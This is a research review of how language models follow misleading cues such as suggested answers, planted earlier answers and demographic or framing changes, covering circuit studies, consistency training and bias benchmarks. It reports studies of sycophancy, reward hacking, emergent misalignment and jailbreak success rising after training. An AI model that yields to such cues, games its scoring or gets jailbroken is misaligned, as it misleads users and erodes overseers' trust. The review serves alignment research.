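With all four cues pooled, the eight heads reversed 92% of flips in Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, the top eight reversed only 44% and the top sixteen 58%, so the cues' influence was spread over many more heads.

The total could be high even if each type of cue acted through a separate mechanism, with two heads for each. The researchers therefore chose the heads again using only three types of cue and tested them on the fourth.

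| Cue left out when choosing heads | Flips reversed, Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Flips reversed, Gemma 2 9B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer | 90 | 75 |
| Fake earlier answer from the model | 98 | 60 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 81 | 69 |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 93 | 69 |

If each cue had its own heads, these figures would be close to those for random heads, which averaged 1% to 6%. Each figure is based on only 32 to 40 flips, so small differences between them mean little, but the four cues clearly work mostly through the same heads in these two models.

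Some of this sharing may come from the multiple-choice format. Any cue that changes the answer must change the choice of letter, so different cues might share only that last step. The researchers acknowledge that the heads they identified may overlap with those other studies have linked to picking answer letters. When they asked for the text of an option and used cues that named no letter, patching reversed only 20% of flips in Gemma 2 2B and 15% in Llama, though random heads reversed under 4%. On open trivia questions where the user stated a wrong belief, patching reversed 15.6% in Gemma and 7.1% in Llama. The best random set in Llama reversed 5.4%, so the circuit had almost no demonstrable role in Llama's answers to these questions.

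### Cue-following before and after alignment

The heads seem to acquire their role before alignment. When the researchers copied the base model's query and output weights for six of these heads into an aligned model, the aligned model gave the cued answer on 81% to 82% of test prompts, compared with 80% before. If alignment had built cue-following into those weights, copying the base weights should have removed it. Base models also often follow cues when given questions as plain text. They appear to resist cues in chat format mainly because most of them can barely answer questions in that format.

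Fine-tuning the Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a cue, was enough to change this. In chat format, the fine-tuned model gave the cued answer 86% to 94% of the time, at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Patching the eight heads from Meta's own aligned model reversed 54% to 73% of the new flips, while patching random heads reversed at most 3%.

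Two families of open models, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, have public versions from each stage of training, so the researchers could compare the models before and after the final reinforcement learning stage. In 12 of 13 tests, a cue raised the probability of the option it pointed to by more after this stage than before it. The increases in this effect ranged from 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points, and 11 were significant. The exception was a 70-billion-parameter model whose weights had hardly changed during that stage.

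A single stage of training increased the cue's effect in 19 of 20 combinations of model and cue type, as one would expect if it strengthened a mechanism that the cues share. But the increases were very uneven. In the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, the effect of a wrong worked example grew by 13.2 points and that of a user's suggestion by only 0.9, so training must also have changed something specific to each cue.

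Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily make models more susceptible to cues. Meta's aligned model was about 15 points less susceptible than Tulu, which started from the same base model.

### Shared heads but different directions

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found less evidence of a shared mechanism across seven types of cue and five model families. For each cue, they took the model's average activations when it gave in and subtracted the average when it resisted. Subtracting the resulting direction from the activations while the model ran restored 7% to 20% of the answers the cue had changed, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

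The directions for different cues overlapped most in Qwen, less in Gemma and Mistral, and not significantly in Llama or OLMo. In Llama, the directions for a user's suggestion and for a fake earlier answer pointed opposite ways, although both cues indicate that a particular option is right.

The two findings are compatible. Patching identifies the components that carry a cue's influence, while a direction summarises the model's whole state at the last token, which can also reflect the type of cue. *Many Biases, One Circuit* cites another 2026 study that likewise found that forms of sycophancy have distinct representations but involve mostly the same attention heads.

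*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence of separate mechanisms, using a definition of sycophancy that covers more than accepting wrong answers. It compares three behaviors: agreeing with a user's mistake, praising the user, and agreeing when the user is right. Each had its own direction in the model's activations, and the researchers could strengthen or weaken one behavior without affecting the others. Training a model not to accept wrong answers may therefore not reduce its flattery.

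Chua and colleagues' results offer a rough check on which kind of similarity predicts transfer, because three of their held-out cues are among the four that share heads. After GPT-3.5 was trained against a user's suggestion, the planted earlier answer kept far more of its effect than the wrong worked example or the irrelevant fact did. If sharing heads were enough, training should have reduced the planted answer's effect at least as much as the others', since in Llama heads chosen without it reversed 98% of its flips. The opposed directions in Llama fit the weaker transfer to the planted answer better. But GPT-3.5 is a different model, and in Gemma the planted answer was the cue that shared heads the least. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would measure the overlap between many pairs of cues in one model, train against one cue in each pair, and check whether pairs with more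 overlap show more transfer.

### Demographic bias in Gemma 2 9B

Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, studied demographic bias in Gemma 2 9B, one of the models in which cues share heads. They gave it lists of eight words and had it label each one. In some tasks it assigned a race or gender to first names, which requires real knowledge about names. In others it assigned a race, gender or level of education to professions such as nurse and engineer. Shan and Mueller wanted to remove the stereotypes about professions without damaging the model's ability to recognise names.

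They used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many parts, each tending to respond to a recognisable kind of text. In every layer, they set the 100 most important features for a task to zero. They chose these features either by attribution, which estimates how much each feature affects the probability of the model's answer, or by correlation, which picks the features most active when a given group is involved.

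The bias score is Σ P(c) log(P(c)/R(c)), where P(c) is the share of the model's answers that use label c and R(c) is a reference share. For race and gender the reference is an equal split, and for education it comes from US labour statistics. A score of zero means the model's shares match the reference exactly. The table gives the scores after removing features chosen by attribution on the profession tasks.

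| Features removed | Race bias | Gender bias | Education bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.910 | 0.686 | 1.692 |
| Race | 0.700 | – | 2.018 |
| Gender | – | 0.662 | 2.266 |
| Education | 0.821 | 0.619 | 2.969 |

Removing race features reduced racial bias. Removing features chosen on the name task reduced it further, lowering the bias score by 34%, while accuracy at recognising race from names fell only from 94.9% to 92.9%. The same method made education bias 75% worse, because without those features the model tended to answer "Bachelor" whatever the profession. Choosing features by correlation instead reduced education bias by 31% but made racial bias worse. Shan and Mueller conclude that bias arises from "task-specific mechanisms", so no single edit will work for every task.

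The results show that one editing method doesn't suit every bias, but they are weaker evidence that the biases have separate mechanisms. Removing education features reduced gender bias more than removing gender features did, which suggests some overlap. Two cells in the table are blank because the published tables don't include the comparisons most relevant to transfer, which are the effect of race features on gender bias and the effect of gender features on race bias. The improvement on gender was also very limited. Features from the name task lowered the average score by 6%, and almost all of that came from three of the 41 professions (cook, CEO and supervisor).

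Further tests gave mixed evidence. When the researchers had the model write the label before the word instead of after it, removing race features generally increased racial bias, so the edit was narrow enough to depend on the order of two words. But removing gender features also helped on a quite different task, working out whom a pronoun referred to, where accuracy on sentences that defy gender stereotypes rose from 69.6% to 79.6%. This gain probably did not come from the particular features removed, because two edits with no features in common raised accuracy to 78.3% and 78.9%.

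### Noise and blur in image classifiers

Computer vision researchers faced the same question earlier, in a form that is easier to measure. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on pictures with one kind of distortion and tested them on others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. The two look similar to people, but a network trained on either one did well on that kind of noise and was close to chance on the other.

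Variety in training didn't help much. Networks trained on eight conditions, with one of the two kinds of noise left out, correctly identified 11% to 14% of images with the missing noise. Chance was about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

This failure depended partly on how the researchers trained the networks. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues took a network that could already classify clean images and trained it further, adding a carefully chosen amount of noise to half of the images. The network became more robust to many distortions it hadn't been trained on. Rusak and colleagues point out that Geirhos and colleagues had used "vastly higher noise severities".

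Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, then showed that similarity predicts how far such training transfers. They represented each alteration of an image by the average change f it causes in the last hidden layer of a classifier. The distance between a training scheme and a test distortion is

min over a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖,

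where a ranges over alterations sampled from the training scheme and c over samples of the distortion. The minimum matters because a few similar examples are enough, even if most of the training images are quite different.

One study trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of 15 test distortions, the rank correlation between error and the distance from the training alterations to the distortion was above 0.6. Some similarities were not obvious in advance. For example, training on shifted images helped with blur, because overlaying shifted copies of an image produces something like motion blur.

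Mintun and colleagues then built a benchmark of ten distortions unlike those in the standard one but equally hard for an ordinary network. All the specialised training methods they tested did worse on it than on the standard benchmark, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points. A method that adds noise to square patches cut the error rate by 8.8 points on the standard benchmark but by only 1.1 on the new one. AugMix, which blends many different alterations, cut it by 8.9 points on the standard benchmark and 5.3 on the new one. Mintun and colleagues think the broader training transferred better because it was more likely to include something similar to a new distortion.

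Current models have trained on web image collections so large that they already include the standard distortions. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six artificial ones, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, so some of their robustness is general. But one large model that identified 99.8% of undistorted images identified only 24.6% to 88.2% of distorted ones, depending on the distortion.

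The lesson for language models is that transfer varies in degree, and that similarity inside the network may predict it better than similarity as people judge it. But noise and blur damage the evidence in an image, whereas a name or a hint leaves the relevant text intact, so the numbers from image models don't apply to language models.

### Predictions for names, dialect, formatting and answer order

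A name on a résumé doesn't point to an answer option, so the shared heads have no cued letter to pick up. If those heads explain why training against one hint weakens others, that training should not change how a model treats names. Training on names should carry over to stated race to the extent that the model represents both as race. Sun and colleagues found that an aligned Llama model represents racially coded names as race, which makes this transfer plausible. No one has tested either prediction by tracing the mechanism behind a hiring decision.

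Transfer to dialect is harder to predict because dialect might affect a decision by several routes. If a model infers the writer's race from dialect and then applies a racial stereotype, training it to ignore names should help. If dialect instead makes the writer seem less educated, training on names should do little, but training the model not to penalize hedging or informal wording might help. Shan and Mueller provide a slight reason to take the second route seriously. The internal features that contributed most to the model's answers about names responded mainly to formal, technical and academic text, and removing them reduced stereotyping about professions. But the researchers describe only a handful of these features and did not test dialect.

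Whether a formatting feature acts through the same mechanism as other cues should depend on whether it singles out an answer. A black square beside one answer does, and in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu model, its influence increased during reinforcement learning largely through the same middle layers as for other cues. Capital letters or typing errors throughout a question don't favor any particular answer, so training against hints should not change their effect. Chua and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 remained just as sensitive to rewording, which fits this prediction, but they did not examine the mechanism.

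The account makes no firm prediction about answer order. Changing the order adds no text for the model to attend to, which fits the failure of Chua and colleagues' training. But a preference for the first option must also end in a choice of letter, and could pass through some of the same heads. Patching those heads on questions where only the order has changed would show whether it does, without any new training.

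## Whether models learn to judge relevance or only to discount the trained cue

A model trained to ignore a user's hints might have learned to judge whether text bears on the question, or only to give less weight to text that looks like a hint. If it judges relevance, it should resist kinds of cue it was not trained on and still benefit from correct suggestions. If it only discounts hints, it should do neither. A model that ignored everything except the question would also resist new kinds of cue, but it would not benefit from correct suggestions.

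Some cues, such as race in a hiring decision, should have no effect on a model's answer. But people who suggest an answer are often right, so a model that is unsure should give their view some weight, especially if the suggested answer looks plausible.

### Four methods on the same data

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* reports both tests. Gupta and colleagues applied four kinds of consistency training to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each method makes something match between the prompt with the cue and the prompt without it:

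- BCT matches the words of the response.
- Activation consistency training (ACT) matches the model's internal activations.
- Attention consistency training (AttCT) matches the weights that each attention head gives to the words of the question.
- Rate matching matches how often the model picks the cued option.

All four used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions and one type of cue, a suggested answer placed before the question. The test used new questions with the trained cue and five other cues: a planted earlier answer, an irrelevant fact, wrong worked examples, an argument for a wrong option, and black squares. The models replied with a single letter and no reasoning. For questions that a model answered correctly without a cue, the table gives the percentage on which a wrong cue made it switch to the cued option.

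| | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, held-out cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, held-out cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 42.1 |
| BCT | 11.6 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 42.1 |
| ACT | 24.1 | 47.9 | 23.6 | 32.6 |
| AttCT | 25.7 | 48.6 | 27.4 | 34.8 |
| Rate matching | 9.1 | 28.2 | 4.2 | 18.8 |

Every method made the models less likely to follow the trained cue, with a smaller effect on held-out cues. Rate matching transferred best, but on Gemma this was partly because the trained model favoured answer D. It chose D on 54% of questions without a cue, so it would seldom follow a cue to A, B or C. Once the researchers allowed for this, rate matching did about as well as BCT on Gemma's held-out cues, but it kept a clear lead on Llama.

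BCT left the average on Llama unchanged, but it affected individual cues very differently. The influence of the planted earlier answer fell from 75.1% to 58.0%, while that of the argument for a wrong option rose from 50.9% to 74.3%. Results also differ between models. Chua and colleagues found that wrong worked examples lost more of their influence than any other held-out cue in GPT-3.5, but on Gemma, BCT left the influence of these examples about the same. It is therefore hard to predict which cues a given round of training will weaken.

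BCT's transfer looks better against a control than it does in the table. For the control, Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same answers and general instructions, but with no cue in the prompts. Gemma then followed held-out cues 57.4% of the time and Llama 54.5%, both more often than before fine-tuning. Compared with this control, BCT reduced the influence of held-out cues by 15 points in Gemma and 12 in Llama. On Gemma, the control also achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction for the trained cue, so much of that reduction did not come from practice at ignoring cues.

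### Correct cues and wrong cues

To test selectivity, Gupta and colleagues took questions that a model got wrong both before and after training when no cue was present. They added a suggestion that named either the right answer or another wrong one, and placed it before the answer options. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model chose the suggested option before and after training.

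| | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| ACT | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| AttCT | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| Rate matching | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

(The starting figures vary because each row uses the questions that the particular trained model also got wrong.)

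Correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones. After BCT, Gemma accepted the right answer from a user only 6% of the time on questions it could not answer alone. The models were already poor at telling right suggestions from wrong ones before training, when they followed correct suggestions only 2 to 10 points more often than wrong ones on these questions. The training therefore removed most of the help that a well-informed user could give, without teaching the models to judge which suggestions to follow.

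In a broader comparison with cues at four places in the prompt, training reduced the influence of correct cues 1.10 to 1.36 times as much as that of wrong ones, except for BCT on Llama, where the ratio was 3.55 because wrong cues barely lost influence. Gupta and colleagues would have called a method selective only if the ratio were 0.5 or less. The ratios are closer to 1 when each reduction is measured as a proportion of the starting level, because the models followed correct cues more often before training. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, but they had predicted that every method would make correct cues less effective, and this held in every run on both models.

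### Why ignoring the cue is the best solution

The reason lies in what the training rewards. Let p₀(y | q) be the probability that the original model gives answer y to question q when there is no cue. When BCT adds a cue c to the question, it trains the new model p to minimise

−Σ p₀(y | q) log p(y | q, c),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. For any question, this is smallest when p(y | q, c) = p₀(y | q), whatever c is. Suppose a model picks the right answer, B, 30% of the time, and a user's suggestion of B raises this to 70%. BCT trains the model back towards 30%, even though it will then be wrong more often.

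The other three methods have the same property. The distance between two sets of activations or attention weights is zero if the cue changes nothing, and rate matching trains the model to pick the cued option as often as it does without the cue. None of these objectives includes the right answer. The cue was right in 239 of the 1,213 training questions, but BCT's target disagreed with it in 144 of those 239 for Gemma and 114 for Llama. In those cases, BCT trained the model to give its own wrong answer instead of the correct one the cue suggested.

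A model can also satisfy objectives of this kind in useless ways. For example, a model that always answers D is perfectly consistent. At several of the learning rates Gupta and colleagues tried, rate matching made Gemma give the same letter for nearly every question. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, argue for consistency as a general principle of training, but say developers should combine it with an objective tied to correct answers or rewards.

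This argument explains why correct cues lose influence, but it doesn't settle how broad the learned rule will be.

### The same sentence in a different place

In training, the cue always came before the question. Gupta and colleagues moved it to test whether what the models had learned depended on its position. The table gives the percentage by which each method reduced how often the models followed a wrong cue. A negative number means the cue had more influence than before training.

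| | Gemma, before question | Gemma, after options | Gemma, end of prompt | Llama, before question | Llama, after options | Llama, end of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95 | 40 | 18 | 72 | −15 | −21 |
| ACT | 92 | 13 | 9 | 93 | 10 | 7 |
| AttCT | 91 | 6 | 3 | 92 | 7 | 5 |
| Rate matching | 92 | 54 | 38 | 97 | 75 | 62 |

Only rate matching on Llama held up well. Rate matching's results on Gemma after the options are due in large part to the preference for D, and they fall to 18% and 10% under a stricter count.

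The greater initial strength of cues near the end of a prompt does not explain the difference. Among cues of similar initial strength, ACT on Llama removed 82% of cue-following when the cue came before the options and 17% when it came after them. New wordings made little difference by comparison, as the models mostly resisted unfamiliar phrasings before the options about as well as the kind used in training. The effect of position is strong evidence against the idea that the models had learned to judge relevance, because "I believe the answer is B" is no more relevant at the end of a prompt than at the start.

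Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. After training, the attention heads known to carry cues to the answer still accounted for most of the remaining errors. When Gupta and colleagues reset those heads to the values they had without the cue, they corrected 84% to 91% of these errors on Gemma and 60% to 81% on Llama, compared with 82% and 65% for the original models. Resetting random heads corrected at most 12%.

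ACT and AttCT seem to work mainly by changing what reaches these heads. When the researchers copied attention weights from a block of layers before the circuit into the original model, this reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement. Copying weights from the layers after the circuit reproduced at most 8%. Cues that the earlier layers don't filter out can therefore still change the answer through these heads.

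### Changing the training examples

When the training cues were placed at four different positions, BCT removed 93% of cue-following for cues at the end of the prompt on Gemma, up from 18%, and 55% on Llama, where it had previously increased cue-following. On Llama, however, the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72% to 38%. Varying the position made the learned rule broader, much as varied wording did for Chua and colleagues, but it did not make the rule selective, since correct cues still lost more influence than wrong ones.

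Gupta and colleagues also tried to teach selectivity directly by using the answer key. They kept BCT's target when it was right, replaced a wrong target when the cue named the right answer, and dropped the remaining questions. On Gemma, this reduced the influence of correct cues by 24 points, compared with 38 under ordinary BCT, but it reduced the influence of wrong cues by only 23 points, compared with 30, so the training was weaker overall but not selective. A version that chose targets as though the cue were right 80% of the time did no better, and neither version clearly reduced the influence of wrong cues on Llama.

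The researchers had predicted that both versions would preserve more of the good influence on Gemma. Of their 27 scored predictions, 14 held. The failures included the predictions that BCT would transfer best on Gemma and that every method would lose much of its effect when the cue came after the options. Several verdicts were too close to call, and the researchers wrote the later predictions after seeing earlier results. Even so, a public list with 13 failures makes it less likely that they reported only the analyses that suited them.

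### Training models to accept good evidence

Consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore bare hints, is harder to defend if it also makes the model ignore real evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep a right answer when a user objected without giving a reason. They then tested whether the models would correct a wrong answer after reading a reference note.

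The training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, the model also used the note less in at least one of the two ways the researchers presented it. The largest loss was in Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset, where yielding fell by 33 points and correct updating by 54. Training on both behaviours together helped, but they still did not both improve in seven of the 16 combinations.

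Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had more success. They had two models debate trivia questions and generated several replies at each turn. A reply scored well if it gave the right answer or led to right answers later. Training then favoured the higher-scoring reply, whether that meant keeping a right answer or giving up a wrong one. The table shows percentage accuracy on new debates.

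| | 8B, keeps right answer | 8B, accepts correction | 70B, keeps right answer | 70B, accepts correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 | 27.1 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| Trained only to resist | 54.7 | 19.4 | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| Trained to do both | 61.7 | 60.2 | 80.4 | 68.7 |

Training only to resist made both models far worse at accepting corrections, though the larger model's result overstates the effect because in some runs it stopped answering questions. Balanced training avoided this problem and also carried over to a different test, in which an adversary argued for false claims over several rounds. The 70B model's rate of adopting those claims fell from 61% to 23%.

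Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that whether the smaller balanced model changed its answer depended almost entirely on the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident each side sounded had no significant effect. This is close to what judging relevance would require, though trivia is a favourable case because a model often recognises a right answer that it failed to produce.

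Balanced examples may not be enough if the labels don't reflect whether a source is reliable. In *Resist, Update, Reject*, Yang and Yeung (2026) first trained a model to resist bare pressure and accept testimony, regardless of the source's reliability. This training could make the model more or less deferential, but it could not teach it to distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones. As they gave more weight to accepting testimony, Qwen2.5 7B went from never accepting a reliable source to accepting one 97% of the time, while its rate of rejecting a source no more accurate than a coin toss fell from 85% to zero.

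They then stated the source's reliability, r, in the prompt and trained the model to switch only when r exceeded p, the strength of the evidence for its own answer. If p is 0.8, a source that is right 75% of the time should not change the answer, but one that is right 90% of the time should. Training that compared good and bad responses raised accuracy on these decisions from 64% to 84%. Training the model to imitate the same good responses produced only 50% accuracy, which may help explain why BCT with an answer key failed, since it also works by imitation. The learned rule carried over to percentages, but accuracy was only 43% when the prompt gave reliability as a count, such as "3 of 4 comparable cases".

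Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers can also preserve a model's use of helpful cues, at least for the type of cue it was trained on. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, correct claims about popular opinion helped the model about as much after training as before, while wrong claims harmed it much less than they had before training.

### When the model's own answer is the problem

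Consistency training teaches a model to behave with the cue as it does without it, so the result depends on how good the model's behaviour is without the cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave models particular faults and then applied seven consistency methods, including BCT and ACT.

Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, fell by 55 percentage points with ACT and 49 with BCT. Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on a narrow harmful task, fell by about 17 points with either method. But sycophancy rose by 19 points with ACT and 10 with BCT, although the BCT runs varied too much for the rise to be statistically clear.

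Africa and Mani explain that their sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers to the plain prompts as well, so the training copied the fault it was supposed to remove. The models in earlier studies usually answered plain prompts well. Ordinary preference training also seems to protect against this problem. In Africa and Mani's comparison of Llama 3.1 models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 20 points on average in the base versions and left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions.

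They also trained models to rely on an irrelevant feature, for example to predict a restaurant review's rating from whether it mentioned "ambiance". ACT increased this reliance by an average of 9.5 points and BCT reduced it by 13.2, but neither effect was consistent across runs.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to new kinds of prompt. In one, a user rejects every answer for up to 20 turns, and Gemma 3 27B starts writing replies that resemble distress. BCT reduced the average distress score from 4.5 to 0.5 on a ten-point scale, but it also raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. A model that had learned to judge what was relevant would not have become easier to jailbreak.

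They also found that BCT on jailbreaks reduced the influence of a user's suggested answer by 58%, although the training data contained no such suggestions. They take this as a sign that both problems call for the same correction, which is learning to resist a confident but misleading context. But jailbreaks succeeded about as often after training (51%) as before (49%), so it is unclear what the model learned to resist.

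### Small models and one-letter answers

The four-method comparison used models with two and eight billion parameters and required them to answer immediately with a letter. BCT and rate matching were designed for models that reason in writing before they answer. Such models can check a suggestion against the facts before accepting it, so the direct-answer format may hide some ability to tell good cues from bad. The training was also light, adjusting only a small set of added weights.

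Some evidence suggests that the main findings extend beyond this setting. Position also mattered for Gautam and colleagues' 27B model, which wrote full replies. Biographical facts about a notorious figure can lead a model to adopt that person's identity. BCT with facts about Hitler prevented this for 43 other figures when the facts came before the question, but no consistency method worked when they came after it. On selectivity, *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) used two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. According to Gupta and colleagues, training with a target equivalent to BCT's made both models agree less with users who suggested the right answer.

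*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that, among frontier and open models, those that gave in to users more often also tended to make more use of helpful new information. The correlation was 0.90 among the open models. Instructing models to resist the user, one of the remedies tested, showed the same trade-off. The two tendencies can be separated, however, since balanced training made Llama 3.1 70B better both at keeping right answers and at accepting corrections.

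## Whether models are more sensitive to unfamiliar features than to familiar ones

In the experiments on hints, researchers chose the training cue, so they knew which other cues were new to the model. Outsiders can only guess which features are new to a commercial model. Developers have had years to train against the biases that name swaps and BBQ measure, and have probably done less about the influence of formatting or an expert's credentials. If training taught models to ignore only race and gender, these less familiar features should change real decisions more often than race and gender do. Both kinds of feature should matter about as little as a trivial edit if models learned to ignore anything irrelevant.

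The displacement view also predicts that unfamiliar features will have a larger effect than familiar ones, since it holds that training a model to ignore familiar features increases the effect of others. Comparing features in a finished model therefore can't distinguish displacement from narrow learning, but it can provide evidence against general transfer.

### Names, credentials and framing

The most direct comparison comes from ICE-Guard, the framework Basu and Chakraborty used to measure the 2.2% flip rate for demographic swaps. They also tested two other kinds of swap. Authority swaps change the source of a claim, for example from a Harvard study to a community college study. Framing swaps restate a fact, so that a 95% survival rate becomes a 5% death rate. The benchmark has 100 short cases for each kind of swap in each of ten fields, and every case ends in a forced choice, such as whether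 to buy, hold or sell a stock.

Across eleven models, authority swaps flipped 5.8% of decisions and framing swaps flipped 5.0%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that alignment work has reduced models' sensitivity to demographics but has focused less on other features. This is what we would expect if learning is narrow, but much of the difference in sensitivity comes from one field.

| | Demographic | Authority | Framing |
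|---|---|---|---|
| Mean flip rate, all ten fields (%) | 2.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Finance only (%) | 4.7 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
| Mean of the other nine fields (%) | 1.9 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Number of flips, all fields | 24 | 62 | 54 |
| Number of flips without finance | 19 | 38 | 32 |

(The counts follow from the published rates, and add up to the 140 flips that the paper reports.)

Authority swaps flipped 24 decisions in finance alone, as many as demographic swaps flipped in all ten fields. In the other nine fields, authority swaps flipped decisions about twice as often as demographic swaps, but the average flip rates for authority, framing and demographic swaps were all below the noise floor of about 5%. Of the 30 combinations of field and swap, only three have confidence intervals entirely above 5%: authority in finance, authority in hiring and framing in finance.

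The samples were also small. The benchmark has 100 cases per combination, but each model was tested on only about ten of them, so one flip changes a model's rate in that combination by ten percentage points. Pooling the fields gives about 100 pairs per model for each kind of swap, and ten of the eleven models flipped more often on authority than on demographics. Chance would rarely produce such a consistent pattern. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which flipped twice on demographics and once each on authority and framing. Basu and Chakraborty's table therefore contradicts their statement that demographics were never a model's worst category, though only by one flip.

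Also, some authority flips may not be mistakes. The source of a stock recommendation, for example, is evidence of how good the recommendation is, so a careful human investor might respond to the source too.

A framing flip is harder to defend when the two phrasings are logically equivalent, as survival and death rates are. The framing results are therefore better evidence that models respond to irrelevant features nobody trained for. Without finance, however, there were only 32 framing flips to 19 demographic ones, and that difference is not quite large enough to rule out chance.

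Basu and Chakraborty also tested GPT-5.2 on 300 cases built from the records of real criminal defendants. Demographic swaps flipped 7.5% of its decisions, authority swaps 14% and framing swaps 16%. Demographic swaps again had the least effect, but the authority and framing figures come from only 50 pairs each, and the confidence intervals overlap. On the invented cases, demographic swaps flipped 2% of GPT-5.2's decisions, so realistic material may bring out familiar biases as well as unfamiliar ones.

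Their remedy doesn't require anyone to know which features are irrelevant. The model fills in a form with facts such as credit history and debt, and a fixed program makes the decision from the form. This lowered the flip rate in seven of nine models, including Kimi-K2.5, where it fell from 5.5% to zero. In GPT-5.2 it rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because the model filled in the form inconsistently. Flips disappeared from hiring decisions, but in education the rate of framing flips rose from zero to 16.3%.

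### An automated search for unfamiliar features

ICE-Guard covers only features that its designers thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this part of the work. Their search looks for features that change a model's decisions without appearing among the reasons it gives. They ran it on seven models in three tasks: hiring, loan approval and university admissions. It has four steps:

1. **Propose features.** Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 model receives these 30 applications, but not the tested model's answers, and lists features that might influence a biased reader.
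2. **Make paired inputs.** A second model writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without. A third rates a sample of the pairs, and the search discards the feature unless at least 75% of them differ in little else.
3. **Test in stages.** The tested model decides on both versions, starting with 20 applications from each group and doubling the number at each stage. McNemar's test checks whether the flips lean in one direction.
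4. **Exclude features the model cites.** The search drops a feature if the model gives it as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, either to the original applications or to the pairs on which its decision flipped.

Testing many features repeatedly creates many opportunities for false findings. The search therefore divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of features tested, to give a final threshold α′, and applies a stricter one at earlier stages. If t is the share of applications used so far, the threshold is

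2(1 − Φ(z/√t)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the cut-off corresponding to α′. If α′ is 0.001, a result based on half of the applications needs a p-value of about 0.000003 to count. The search also abandons a feature once it has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Together, the two rules for stopping early save about a third of the cost.

The table gives the size of the net effects the search reported, in percentage points, with the number of models in brackets. Every gender effect favoured women, and every race effect favoured minority applicants (Black applicants in the hiring task).

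| | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2.8–5.1 (5) | 1.5–2.8 (5) | 2.6–6.0 (3) |
| Race or ethnicity | 2.7–5.1 (5) | 2.0–6.0 (2) | 2.6–5.8 (4) |
| Spanish fluency | 4.0 (1) | – | – |
| English proficiency | – | 2.1–4.8 (3) | – |
| Formal writing | – | 3.3–4.4 (2) | – |

On this evidence, the new features were no more influential than the familiar ones. The models did not ignore race and gender, which still had net effects of about 3 to 5 points in hiring. Of the 90 features that entered testing in the hiring task, Spanish fluency was the only one reported that did not concern gender or race. The researchers found no significant effect of formal writing in hiring or of Spanish fluency in the other two tasks, so the new findings also didn't carry over well between tasks.

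But the search is a poor way to rank features by influence, because its last step removes features that the models often mention, including many with the largest effects. Living near the job raised the interview rate by 20 points, and showing a willingness to learn raised it by 18. The models cited both as reasons, and an employer might well agree with them. English proficiency had an effect of 21.5 points in hiring, about four times the largest reported effect of gender or race there, but the model cited it in 79% of its responses. The last step also hides some familiar biases. In admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses for one version of the race test, so the search excluded that result regardless of its size.

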